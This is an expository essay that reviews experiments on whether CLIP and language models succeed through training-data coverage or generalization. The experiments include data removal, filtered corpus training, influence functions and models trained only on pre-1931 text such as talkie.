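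The researchers labeled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. A natural image preserves the fine texture of fur or wood, while a rendition simplifies or flattens it. They used 13,000 of these images to train classifiers, and set the classifiers so strictly that 98 percent of the images accepted in a validation set were of the right kind. Even so, they found that at least 6.4 percent of the most heavily pruned dataset from the first study, about 12 million images, were renditions. Before any pruning, the share was only slightly higher, at least 7.9 percent.

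The researchers used the classifiers to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION, and set aside the large remainder as ambiguous. They also cleaned the test sets, because some images in the rendition tests were photographs. They then trained CLIP on natural images alone and divided its accuracy by that of a CLIP trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. The ratio was around or above 1 for tests with natural images but about 0.4 for most tests with renditions. These ratios hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

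In a further comparison, they replaced some of the natural images with renditions and kept the total at 57 million. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests:

| Training data | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

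The natural-only set lacks ambiguous images as well as renditions, but the middle rows rule out the missing ambiguous images as the cause of the low score. The mixed sets also lack ambiguous images, and models trained on those sets did slightly better on renditions than the model trained on the random sample.

The researchers also added renditions step by step to different-sized training sets of natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. So CLIP learns something from natural images that helps it with renditions, although each added rendition helped much more than each added natural image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that domain contamination "contributes substantially" to CLIP's strong performance on renditions.

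### Whether the new criterion was a rescue

Between the two studies, the definition of "similar" changed from "closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet" to "in the same style as the test images". This looks like a legitimate revision, because the new definition was tested by an experiment that could have refuted the claim. If the model trained on natural images had also scored about 40 percent on renditions, the claim would have failed under the new definition, as it had under the old one. The group had also described this experiment in the first paper, before anyone knew the result.

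The second paper says its result directly challenges the first, and it does challenge the first paper's suggestion that CLIP does well because large and diverse data teach it features that generalize. But the two sets of scores are compatible, because CLIP can do well on the test sketches without training on near-copies of them, as long as it trains on plenty of other renditions. The claim that CLIP succeeds only where its training data contain near-copies of the test images is still refuted. The claim that it needs training images from the same domain fits both results much better.

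The results still contradict the same-domain version if it is read strictly, because it then rules out any success clearly above chance on a style absent from the data. The rendition tests have between 200 and about 1,000 classes, so guessing would get at most 0.5 percent right, but the natural-only model got 17.8 percent. The experiment supports the weaker claim that more than half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depends on having trained on renditions. The second paper's abstract says that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalization to new domains, which is too strong for a model that kept about 45 percent of its accuracy. The body of the paper says more accurately that CLIP generalizes slightly, but much less than people had assumed.

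A defender of the strict version can attribute the 17.8 percent to renditions left among the natural images. On a separate set of test images, about 95 percent of those the classifier called natural were natural, rather than 98 percent. If even 1 percent of the 57 million natural images were renditions, there would be 570,000 of them, and the mixing experiments showed that relatively few renditions can help a lot. The same researchers could test this explanation by adding 570,000 renditions to the natural images and measuring how much accuracy rises. If it barely rose, that many leftover renditions would be a poor explanation for the 17.8 percent.

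### Fewer styles or no sketches

Removing all renditions also makes the training data less diverse. A model trained only on photographs of dogs may learn to recognize them by their fur, while one also trained on paintings and clip art of dogs may learn their shape, which would help with sketches too. The drop in the second study could therefore come from the missing renditions or from the reduced variety.

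Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two explanations in smaller experiments at the University of Freiburg. They trained CLIP on photographs and added other styles while keeping the size of the dataset comparable. All the models then had to classify the same test sketches:

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
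|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of unrelated things | 36.9% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of the things in the test | 44.3% |

Variety alone closed about 43 percent of the gap between the first row and the last. Whether the 30.1 percent counts against the same-domain version of the claim depends on how broadly a domain is defined. If the domain is sketches, the model did quite well on a kind of image missing from its training data, but if the domain is renditions in general, the clip art and paintings in that data already covered the test.

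The third row may explain why CLIP did so well in the first Tübingen study, which removed sketches close to the test images but left millions of other renditions. Kempf and colleagues think the model may have combined what it had learned from sketches of other things with what it had learned from photographs of the things in the test, though they say other factors could also have contributed. Combining familiar parts in this way is a kind of generalization, but one that people who hold the same-domain or same-method version of the claim would expect.

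The model sometimes fails to recognize a class in a style that is new for that class. When the training sketches showed some of the classes that the model had to choose between, instead of unrelated things, accuracy dropped to 28.1 percent. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen sketched. In a test with Quickdraw, a collection of very simple doodles, the model trained on doodles of some classes and on the other styles. It then recognized 50.7 percent of doodles of those classes but only 1.7 percent of doodles of the rest, although it had seen plenty of doodles and had seen the remaining classes in other styles. Having material of the same kind was therefore not enough for success, just as Olmo 3 failed on many programming problems that had duplicates in its data.

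### Using one CLIP model to judge another

In the first study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used an existing CLIP model to judge which images were similar. They cite evidence that its scores agree well with human judgment, but concede they can't guarantee that they removed every highly similar image. They also compared the scores with those of a larger CLIP model and found rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. This check is weak because two models of the same type may fail to detect the same resemblances. The second study also built its classifiers from CLIP, but people labeled the images used to train and test them. Two more annotators relabeled 3,000 of these images, and the majority label matched the original 93 percent of the time. All the annotators were co-authors of the study, so independent labels would be better.

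Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, doubt that similarity to the nearest training image is the right measure. They trained CLIP models further on some styles of image and tested them on others. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbor in LAION predicted accuracy only weakly. Accuracy depended much more on how close the model, before this further training, had placed the image to the caption with its correct label. It was almost zero for images far from their captions and nearly perfect for images close to them.

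However, this better predictor can't replace similarity in a test of the coverage claim. CLIP classifies an image by finding the closest caption, so the distance to the correct caption largely reflects whether the model could already classify the image. It doesn't show whether the model learned to do so from similar images or by generalizing. Like the similarity function in Domingos's formula, this distance requires a trained model, so it can't define coverage in advance.

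### Distortions meant to be absent from the web

Researchers can also invent a style that the training data are unlikely to contain, instead of removing one from the data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), two of them from the Tübingen group, distorted photographs in six artificial ways, for example by rebuilding them from small tiles of other pictures or covering them with geometric shapes. Models had to choose among 16 classes, so guessing would score about 6 percent. One large model trained on LAION and then on ImageNet scored between 25 and 88 percent, depending on the distortion. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most distortions.

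If the distortions really are new, this is strong evidence against the same-domain version. But Li and colleagues argued that they are new partly by measuring their distance from LAION with a CLIP model, and partly by showing that the new images were harder for models than older distorted ones. The second argument is risky because it defines "unlike the training data" as "difficult for models", which would make the coverage claim's prediction that models fail on unfamiliar images true by definition. Picture mosaics and deliberately glitched images are also popular on the web, so LAION may contain images similar to at least two of the distortions. When the researchers trained the large model further on the distortions themselves, its scores rose to between 67 and 98 percent, so training on them directly still made a big difference.

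Two findings about newer models that work with images and text are compatible with both the generalization claim and the coverage claim. *O3SLM* (Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models do poorly with hand-drawn sketches, and attributes this to the lack of a large dataset that combines sketches, photographs and written instructions. *OODBench* (2026) reports that all the models it tested did significantly worse on its harder out-of-distribution images than on in-distribution ones, and argues that larger models will not automatically overcome the problem.

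### What carries over to text

CLIP chooses from a list of labels, while a language model has to write out its answer, so these percentages are weak evidence of how language models would do. The experimental design carries over much better. A researcher can set a rule for what to remove, train one model on what is left and another on an equally large control set, and report how much of the original score remains. Running the test once with near-copies removed and once with a whole kind of material removed shows which version of the coverage claim the results count against.

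The second kind of removal is harder with text. Sketches and photographs differ in texture almost everywhere in the image, yet the researchers still had to set aside most of LAION as ambiguous. A method such as addition has no characteristic look. To remove it from a corpus, a classifier would have to find textbooks, receipts, recipes and even football reports in which somebody adds up the goals. Neither CLIP study removed a method, so neither tests the same-method version.

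If language models behave like CLIP, removing near-copies of a benchmark's questions from the training data should lower their scores only a little, while removing all text of the same kind should lower them a lot, but not to chance. The earlier finding about practice with the test format fits this pattern, but it came from adding training material rather than removing it.

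## Removing text and retraining language models, and tracing answers to training examples

The coverage claim implies that a model would have failed without the similar data, and the direct way to check this is to train the model again without them. For a single training item, the quantity to measure is its counterfactual memorization. It depends on the loss, a number that is high when a model gives the actual words of a text a low probability. For an item x,

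mem(x) = (average loss on x after training without x) − (average loss on x after training with x)

Each average covers several models because chance in training makes models trained on the same data differ a little. Suppose a worked solution has an average loss of 0.2 when it is in the training data and 2.5 when it isn't. Its counterfactual memorization is 2.3, so the models needed to train on the solution to predict it. If the loss without it were only 0.3, the difference would be 0.1, and the models could have produced nearly the same text without training on it.

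Tiwari and colleagues made this comparison for 50 passages by retraining a small model 50 times. Doing the same for a whole corpus is infeasible, because every item needs a new model and even the modest corpora in this section have up to 196 million sentences. Researchers can reduce the work by training each model on a random half of the corpus, so that the same model can be used in the comparison for every item, either as a model trained with it or as one trained without it. But reliable averages still require many models.

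More computing power wouldn't solve every problem with this measure. If a corpus contains the same solution twice, removing either copy changes little because the other is still there, so both score close to zero even though the model depends on the pair. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists such group effects among the reasons researchers increasingly question removing single items as a standard. The alternative is to remove a whole class of text at once, as the CLIP studies did with images.

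### "A beautiful five days"

Grammar suits this method because a program can find most of the sentences that contain a given construction. Those sentences are direct evidence for the rule that governs the construction. Other sentences are indirect evidence if a learner could work out the rule from them.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which the article "a" goes with a plural noun. They trained models on 100 million tokens, roughly as much language as a person encounters growing up. The construction occurred 2,448 times in this data, in about 0.02 percent of the utterances. They then tested the models on 2,027 examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that were not in the training data. A model got an example right if it scored the correct phrase higher than all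 four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would get 6.25 percent right.

Models trained on the full corpus got about 70 percent right. Misra and Mahowald then removed the 2,448 cases they found, repeated some of the other text to keep the number of tokens the same, and trained new models, which got 47 percent right. Because their search may have missed a few cases, they also trained models on data with 300 scrambled phrases mixed in, to imitate the effect of any that remained. Their conclusions did not change.

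Comparing the 47 percent with 6.25 percent makes it look more impressive than it is. A model that rejected three of the corrupted versions using what it had learned about articles and adjectives in general, and guessed on the fourth, would score 50 percent. A better comparison is with models trained on data in which a scrambled order, as in "five beautiful a days", replaced the real construction. These models scored 37 percent on the scrambled order, less than other models scored on the real order without having seen it. Something in the rest of the English text must therefore help models learn the order in "a beautiful five days".

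The result of this experiment counts against both the near-copy and same-task versions of the coverage claim. One can still defend the same-method version, because the corpus still contained phrases like "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural as a single unit. Misra and Mahowald tested that explanation by removing those phrases too. The unseen construction became 36.5 percent less probable on average, while removing an equal amount of other text did much less harm, so the same-method version passed a test it could have failed.

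### Fifteen rules and an invented word

Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues named the method filtered corpus training in a study that is also a chapter of Jumelet's thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). They built filters for 15 grammatical phenomena and applied each to a corpus of about 83 million words from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they trained models on the text left after filtering, then tested them on minimal pairs, each made up of two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

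Removing the direct evidence generally had modest effects, and Jumelet and his co-authors concluded that language models can generalize from indirect evidence. But some of the filters were narrow. The filter for passives, for example, removed only passive sentences that contained words from the test. A good score on those test pairs is evidence against the near-copy version of the claim, but not against the same-task version, because the corpus still contained many other passives.

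Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added text instead of removing it and got the opposite result. They put invented words into the training sentences. If we write "wug" for such a word, "wug loves herself" is direct evidence that "wug" goes with "herself". The sentence "wug helping the child loves herself" is indirect evidence, because the model has to infer that "herself" refers to the wug, not the child. The models learned from the direct evidence but failed to generalize from the indirect evidence.

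Sindlinger and colleagues think this casts some doubt on the removal studies, because short word sequences left in the corpus might have kept scores modestly above chance. The doubt is reasonable, but the two kinds of study test different kinds of learning. A model in a removal study can learn a general rule from millions of sentences, while a model in Oba and colleagues' study had to learn a fact about one new word from the few sentences that contained it. Their result supports the near-copy version of the claim for that kind of fact, but it is weaker evidence about rules.

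### What a child hears

Chomsky and other linguists have long argued that children hear too little evidence to settle on the right grammatical rules, so some knowledge of grammar must be inborn. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. A standard example is the yes/no question. To turn "The man who can swim will leave" into a question, English speakers move "will" to the front, even though "can" comes first. Sentences that would teach a child to move the main clause's auxiliary verb, rather than simply the first one, are rare.

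In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 50 million words, about as much as a young child hears. They removed the direct evidence for question formation (about 0.2 percent of sentences) and for binding (about 0.07 percent). Binding is the rule that makes "herself" refer to the girl in "The boy said the girl likes herself." In a second condition, they put the direct evidence back at its natural rate. The table gives scores for transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and for a program that only counts strings of up to five words. Guessing scores 50 percent.

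| Rule and amount of text | Transformer, no direct evidence | Transformer, direct evidence | Counting program, no direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 10 million words | 55.7% | 55.0% | 60.7% |
| Questions, 30 million | 54.7% | 53.3% | 56.8% |
| Questions, 50 million | 53.8% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Binding, 10 million | 52.8% | 53.4% | 45.3% |
| Binding, 30 million | 57.6% | 57.3% | 43.1% |
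| Binding, 50 million | 65.1% | 62.1% | 43.1% |

Direct evidence made no consistent difference to the transformers' scores, whereas the same-task version predicts that they would guess without it and do better with it. The scores for questions give little support to the generalization claim either. They are statistically above chance, but the counting program did better, so a model could reach them without having learned the rule.

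The binding score at 50 million words is more impressive, because the counting program failed there. But the study counted a sentence as direct evidence only if its pronoun could refer to more than one person, so simple sentences like "The girl hurt herself" stayed in the corpus. A model could learn from these that "herself" refers to the nearest female noun, and this shortcut gives the right answer in the study's examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sentences they classified as indirect may provide important cues. The result therefore doesn't disprove the same-method version of the claim.

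### Removing facts

The two claims mostly lead to the same expectations about facts. Nobody can deduce a person's birthplace, so people on both sides expect a model to fail if its training data never mention it. *Rewriting History* by Rahul Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) and *Knowledgeless Language Models* by Roi Cohen and colleagues (2026) broadly confirm this. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, both studies show that removing or anonymizing mentions of the people and places involved suppresses the learning of facts about them. But Nadkarni and colleagues also found that removing the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, only partly suppresses the learning of that fact.

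Sindlinger and colleagues ran a removal experiment on a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens. They tested 3,221 facts whose two halves appeared together in at least ten sentences. A fact counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer, from a list of about 32 on average, for all three wordings of the fact. The model trained on the full corpus got 659 right. The researchers then removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of one of those 659 facts. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that half was a name with 30,000 or more mentions, such as France. A model trained on the remaining text still got 398 of the 659 right, about 60 percent.

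The near-copy version, read strictly, rules this out, because the procedure was meant to remove every statement of the fact from the data. A defender can reply that the search missed some statements, since people and places have many names, and Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their matching may be incomplete. The model may also have guessed well, for instance that somebody with a Polish surname was born in Poland. That would be modest generalization, which the same-method version allows.

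The removal also affected competing answers. The new model got 158 facts right that the first model had got wrong, and Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer may have disappeared from the data. With Warsaw gone, for example, the model can correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Likewise, the missing sentences may have had little to do with the loss of some of the 261 facts that the new model got wrong.

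### Influence functions

In all these experiments, somebody had to decide in advance which text might matter. Influence functions start from the model's answer instead, and estimate how much each training example contributed to it without retraining anything. For a training example z and a test item q, the influence score is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes with small changes in the parameters. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Where it curves sharply, moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so removing one example shifts the parameters less. With n training examples, I(z, q)/n estimates how much the loss on q would rise if the researcher removed z and retrained, so a positive score means that z helped.

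A model with one parameter, θ, shows how this works. It predicts θ every time. Its loss on a number x is (θ − x)²/2, so the gradient is θ − x, and H is 1. Training on 100 numbers with an average of 4 gives θ = 4, since the average minimizes the total loss. The test item is 7, so its loss is 4.5 and its gradient is 4 − 7 = −3.

One of the training numbers is 6, with a gradient of 4 − 6 = −2. Its influence score is (−3) × (−2) = 6, so removing it should raise the loss by 6/100 = 0.06. Retraining without it gives θ = 394/99 ≈ 3.98 and a loss of about 4.561, a rise of 0.061. A training number of 1 has a gradient of 3 and a score of −9, so removing it should lower the loss by 0.09, which is also close to the result of retraining.

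This is much less reliable in a real model, because the derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers normally stop before that. The number of entries in H is also the square of the number of parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. The crudest method, GradSim, leaves H out and compares only the two gradients, much as Domingos's similarity function does. TrackStar estimates a correction from the gradients of many examples, and K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate the curvature layer by layer.

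### Slopes and mountains

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model, so they used a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical questions, which covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations.

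The researchers looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01 percent. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55 percent of the factual questions but only two of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they found the answers to 30 percent of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones.

The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed a method. Text or code explaining how to calculate a slope was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from documents that demonstrate them, rather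 than retrieving answers.

People who hold the generalization claim can cite this as evidence against retrieval, but it counts against only the near-copy version. A defender of the same-method version would have predicted the kind of documents that the researchers found. Even the same-task version may still be defensible. A short program that computes the slope between any two points solves every slope question in the test, so a defender can say that the data contained the solution.

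The evidence has a gap even against that version, because an answer's absence from the top 500 documents means little if the sample never contained it. Ruis and colleagues therefore searched part of the sample for answers outside the top 500. They found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 sums, but a complete answer for only one. They also raise the opposite explanation, that the models reason from rare documents that a random sample would miss. They consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents were so clearly relevant and partly because subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are common. That is persuasive for the sums but less so for the slopes, where particular pairs of points may be rare.

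Ruis and colleagues also did not check whether the scores were accurate for pretraining. They showed that removing highly influential examples from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but doing the same for the pretraining of a 35-billion-parameter model would have been far too expensive.

### Do the scores find text that the model needed?

Sindlinger and colleagues made that check on small models. The largest had 356 million parameters and trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The experiment had three steps:

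1. Pick a property, such as a grammatical construction, and separate the sentences that have it from the rest of the corpus.
2. Train one model on everything and another without those sentences, and check that the second has lost the ability.
3. Rank training sentences by their influence on the first model, and count how many of the top ten for each test item come from the separated set.

The last step used only test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because for those the removed sentences seem to have made the difference. The researchers ranked a sample of 5 million sentences. They also gave the influence functions some help, by ranking sentences on how much more they influenced the correct sentence than its ungrammatical partner. These are the results for the largest model:

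| Construction | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after removal | Top-ten hits, GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37% | 15% | 50% |

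In the first two rows, the ability more or less disappeared when the sentences were removed. This supports the same-task version of the claim for these constructions, and the effect is much larger than Patil and colleagues generally found. In the third row, most of the ability survived. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some sentences, and it found only 78 percent of the relevant ones in a hand-checked sample. In the last row, the model had hardly learned the rule even with the sentences included.

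The separated sentences were a small part of the corpus, so even 30 percent is much better than chance. But for three of the four constructions, about half or more of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest came from outside the set. For facts, hits made up at most 35 percent of the top ten in one corpus and 26 percent in the Wikipedia corpus, and TrackStar did best there. An ordinary search program that matches shared words found the sentences with "himself" and "herself" every time. That comparison favors the search program, because the researchers had used the same words to pick out those sentences.

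Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the test item. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" might rank highly, and it could well teach a model something about which pronoun goes with "boy". In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for a fact mentioned only half of it, for example Paris but not France. Others were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame a step in the calculation that gives too much weight to single words in very short sentences.

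### Removing what the scores pick out

When a high-ranking sentence lies outside the removed set, either the score is wrong or the model learned from a source that nobody had thought of. Retraining without such sentences can show which. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, using the Wikipedia corpus, the 15 phenomena and the filters of Patil and colleagues. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 sentences outside the direct evidence that had the highest influence scores, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They then trained a new model with 67 million parameters on the rest, which still included the direct evidence. For comparison, they trained other models after instead removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

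Removing the influential sentences did more harm for all 15 phenomena in each of five repetitions, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences that merely shared words with the test items did less harm. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon typically lowered performance on another by only 0.3 points. The sentences selected using the scores therefore mattered, although none of them matched the filter for the construction in the test.

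Some differences were as large as 44 points, but the largest were generally for rules that the models had barely learned. Even with the full corpus, they scored 55 percent on one such rule and 31 percent on another. Guessing would score 50 percent, so a large drop from around that level means that the model now picks the wrong sentence more often than the right one, not that it has lost an ability.

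For five phenomena, the corpus had enough direct evidence to remove 60,000 sentences of it as well, and this did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. This result counts against the same-task version less than it might seem, because Dai and colleagues chose the indirect sentences for their high scores and the direct ones at random, and any further direct evidence stayed in the corpus. The experiment does show that direct evidence alone wasn't enough for the models to reach their usual scores. The influential sentences met some of the structural conditions in the filters at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, so they often shared part of the construction, as the same-method version predicts.

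### Attribution as a criterion of coverage

Every answer has a most influential training example, however the model arrived at it. This creates the same problem as Domingos's formula if we use influence scores to decide what counts as similar. A model's data would then cover a task if some training example had a high enough influence on the answer. If a defender counts everything that helped as similar, the claim becomes only that a trained model's abilities come from its training, which nobody disputes.

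A fixed threshold would help, but no experiment so far provides a basis for setting one. The threshold would also have to work without a matched wrong answer, because an essay or a proof has no single wrong version whose influence could be subtracted. Sindlinger and colleagues found that, for "himself" and "anymore", ranking text by its influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to recover the relevant text.

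Finding nothing in the top-ranked documents is also weak evidence that the training data don't cover a task. As a rough indication, Ruis and colleagues searched those documents for answers to their factual questions and found none for 45 percent of the questions with the smaller model and 70 percent with the larger. Some of those misses are unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and their sample left out much of the training data. But the search may also miss a fact that the model has certainly read.

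Influence scores are more useful for suggesting what to remove. A researcher can describe the top-ranked text in words, for example as worked examples of slopes, and remove everything that fits the description, including text the ranking missed. Retraining the model then shows whether the ability depended on the removed text. The description can be wrong, and anyone can apply it to a different model. Unlike the raw score, it can therefore define "similar" before the next test.

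### Abilities with no removable source

Sindlinger and colleagues say theirs is the largest study to remove grammatical constructions from a corpus. It used 5.6 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of a trillion, so it is hard to say what would happen at the scale of current models. Removing sentences with "himself" and similar words raised accuracy by 3.6 points in a model trained on 68 million tokens, but lowered it by 44 points at 1.3 billion tokens and by 25 at 5.6 billion. Earlier work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, which Ruis and colleagues build on, found that larger models rely on training text that is more abstractly related to their output. If so, results from small models may make the narrower versions of the coverage claim look stronger than they are.

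Even with a bigger budget, no filter could isolate an ability that a model acquires by combining many sources. Sindlinger and colleagues chose constructions that plausibly depend on particular sentences, but they point out that models may acquire abilities by combining sources instead. Finding a bug in a large program, for example, draws on knowledge of the programming language, arithmetic and the program's purpose. Removing all the text that teaches any of this would delete a large part of the corpus and make the new model worse at nearly everything. If it then failed to find the bug, researchers would learn little about whether it had needed similar bugs in its data. For an idea with a known date of origin, researchers can avoid the filter by training a model only on text written before that date.

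## Models trained only on old text

The programming language Python first appeared in 1991, so a model trained only on text from before 1931 should never have seen a Python program. The date cutoff excludes copies of the test items, reworded versions and all other programs, so researchers don't need a similarity measure or a threshold to filter them out. Testing a deployed model on problems newer than its training data relies on the same idea, but the gap is usually months instead of decades.

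Text from before the cutoff still covers some of what programming requires. Books printed before 1931 explain arithmetic, logic and ciphers, and Ada Lovelace published a step-by-step procedure for a mechanical computer in 1843. A model that learned to program from such books would therefore contradict the same-domain version of the coverage claim but not necessarily the same-method version. The test also depends on the training texts being dated correctly.

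### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented the largest "vintage" model they then knew of. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose 1931 as the cutoff because US copyright had expired on everything older. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on web pages.

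On average, Talkie did worse than its twin on standard benchmarks, but it did about as well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge questions.

Some of talkie's scores already count against the near-copy version of the claim. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that talkie correctly answered 55.8 percent of ARC-Easy, a set of 2,376 school science questions published in 2018. Guessing would get about 25 percent. Modern text can slip into an old corpus, but for that to explain the score, talkie would have had to know about 980 of the answers and guess the rest. A defender of the same-domain version can reply that the corpus must contain plenty of old science textbooks.

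### Python from a few examples

Programming is a harder case for the defender. Levine and colleagues tested vintage models of several sizes, and web-trained models with the same architectures, on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each prompt included some randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The models had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

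The vintage models did far worse than the web-trained ones, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Levine and colleagues published the scores in a chart whose axis ends at 25 percent. They report that every correct solution by a vintage model was either a simple one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. They add that the models' programming ability is still far from notable.

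Allowing 100 attempts makes the test generous. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once. Such scores can show that a model sometimes succeeds outside its training distribution, but they don't refute Marcus's claim, which is about reliability.

### A plus becomes a minus

The most interesting success was on a problem about a cipher. The problem includes a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it asks for a function that decodes the result. The encoding function does this to each letter:

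1. Turn the letter into a number from 0 for "a" to 25 for "z".
2. Add 5.
3. Divide by 26 and keep the remainder, so that letters past "z" start again at "a".
4. Turn the number back into a letter.

The letter "y" is 24, and 24 + 5 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 26, so "y" becomes "d". To decode "d", the program has to subtract 5 from 3. This gives −2, which Python's remainder operation turns into 24, or "y". Talkie produced the correct decoding line by copying the encoding line and changing the first plus sign to a minus.

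Levine and colleagues think this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". On that reading, the model connected "decode" with undoing a step, worked out that subtraction undoes addition, and found the one place to make the change in an unfamiliar notation. It could have learned the first two from old books, but not the third.

Alternatively, the model may have made a lucky edit to a near-copy of the answer in the prompt. That line has four arithmetic signs. If the model copied it and replaced one sign at random with another of Python's +, −, *, / and %, it could produce 16 results, only one of them correct. A hundred such attempts would have a 99.8 percent chance of including the correct one. The success is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless many of the attempts were correct, and the announcement doesn't give that number.

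A few more problems could distinguish between the two readings. A researcher could keep the same encoding function in the prompt but ask for a function that applies the shift twice, where the right edit is to change 5 to 10. Or the encoding function could subtract, so that decoding has to add. A model that understands what the function does should make the right change on each problem much more often than a program that copies the example and edits it at random.

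People who prefer the second reading also have to revise the coverage claim to include the prompt. The revision is legitimate because the claim still rules out success on programs that resemble neither the training data nor the examples. But it makes the claim harder to refute with this test, since the example functions are meant to show the model what Python looks like.

### Old print and modern questions

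Talkie's failures are also hard to interpret because its training text contains many errors. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all the text comes from scans, and the software that converts them to text makes many mistakes. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the software read "the Emerald City" as "the Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such conversions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

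The web-trained twin learned from cleaner text as well as from programs, so we can't attribute all of its lead on HumanEval to the programs. A better comparison would use a model trained on web pages with all the code and writing about computers removed. This would again require a filter, but code is fairly easy to tell from prose.

Modern wording also puts vintage models at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues took questions about everyday activities from HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four options per question, and had a language model rewrite them in the prose of the 1800s. On the rewritten questions, TypewriterLM, their own model with a 1913 cutoff, improved from 36 to 40 percent, while the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66 to 54 percent. Talkie's score hardly changed. A vintage model may therefore fail a modern test partly because of the test's phrasing, even if the model has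 learned what the test is meant to measure.

### Roosevelt and the United Nations

Some of these models' successes may come from later text that leaked into their training data. When asked who was president in 1936, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, after the model's cutoff. It also listed New Deal laws, though it got some of the dates wrong. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms.

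Later text gets into the training data when a library has recorded the wrong date, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. It can also get in during transcription. Levine and colleagues found that systems based on modern vision-language models make fewer transcription errors but sometimes insert modern facts that aren't on the page.

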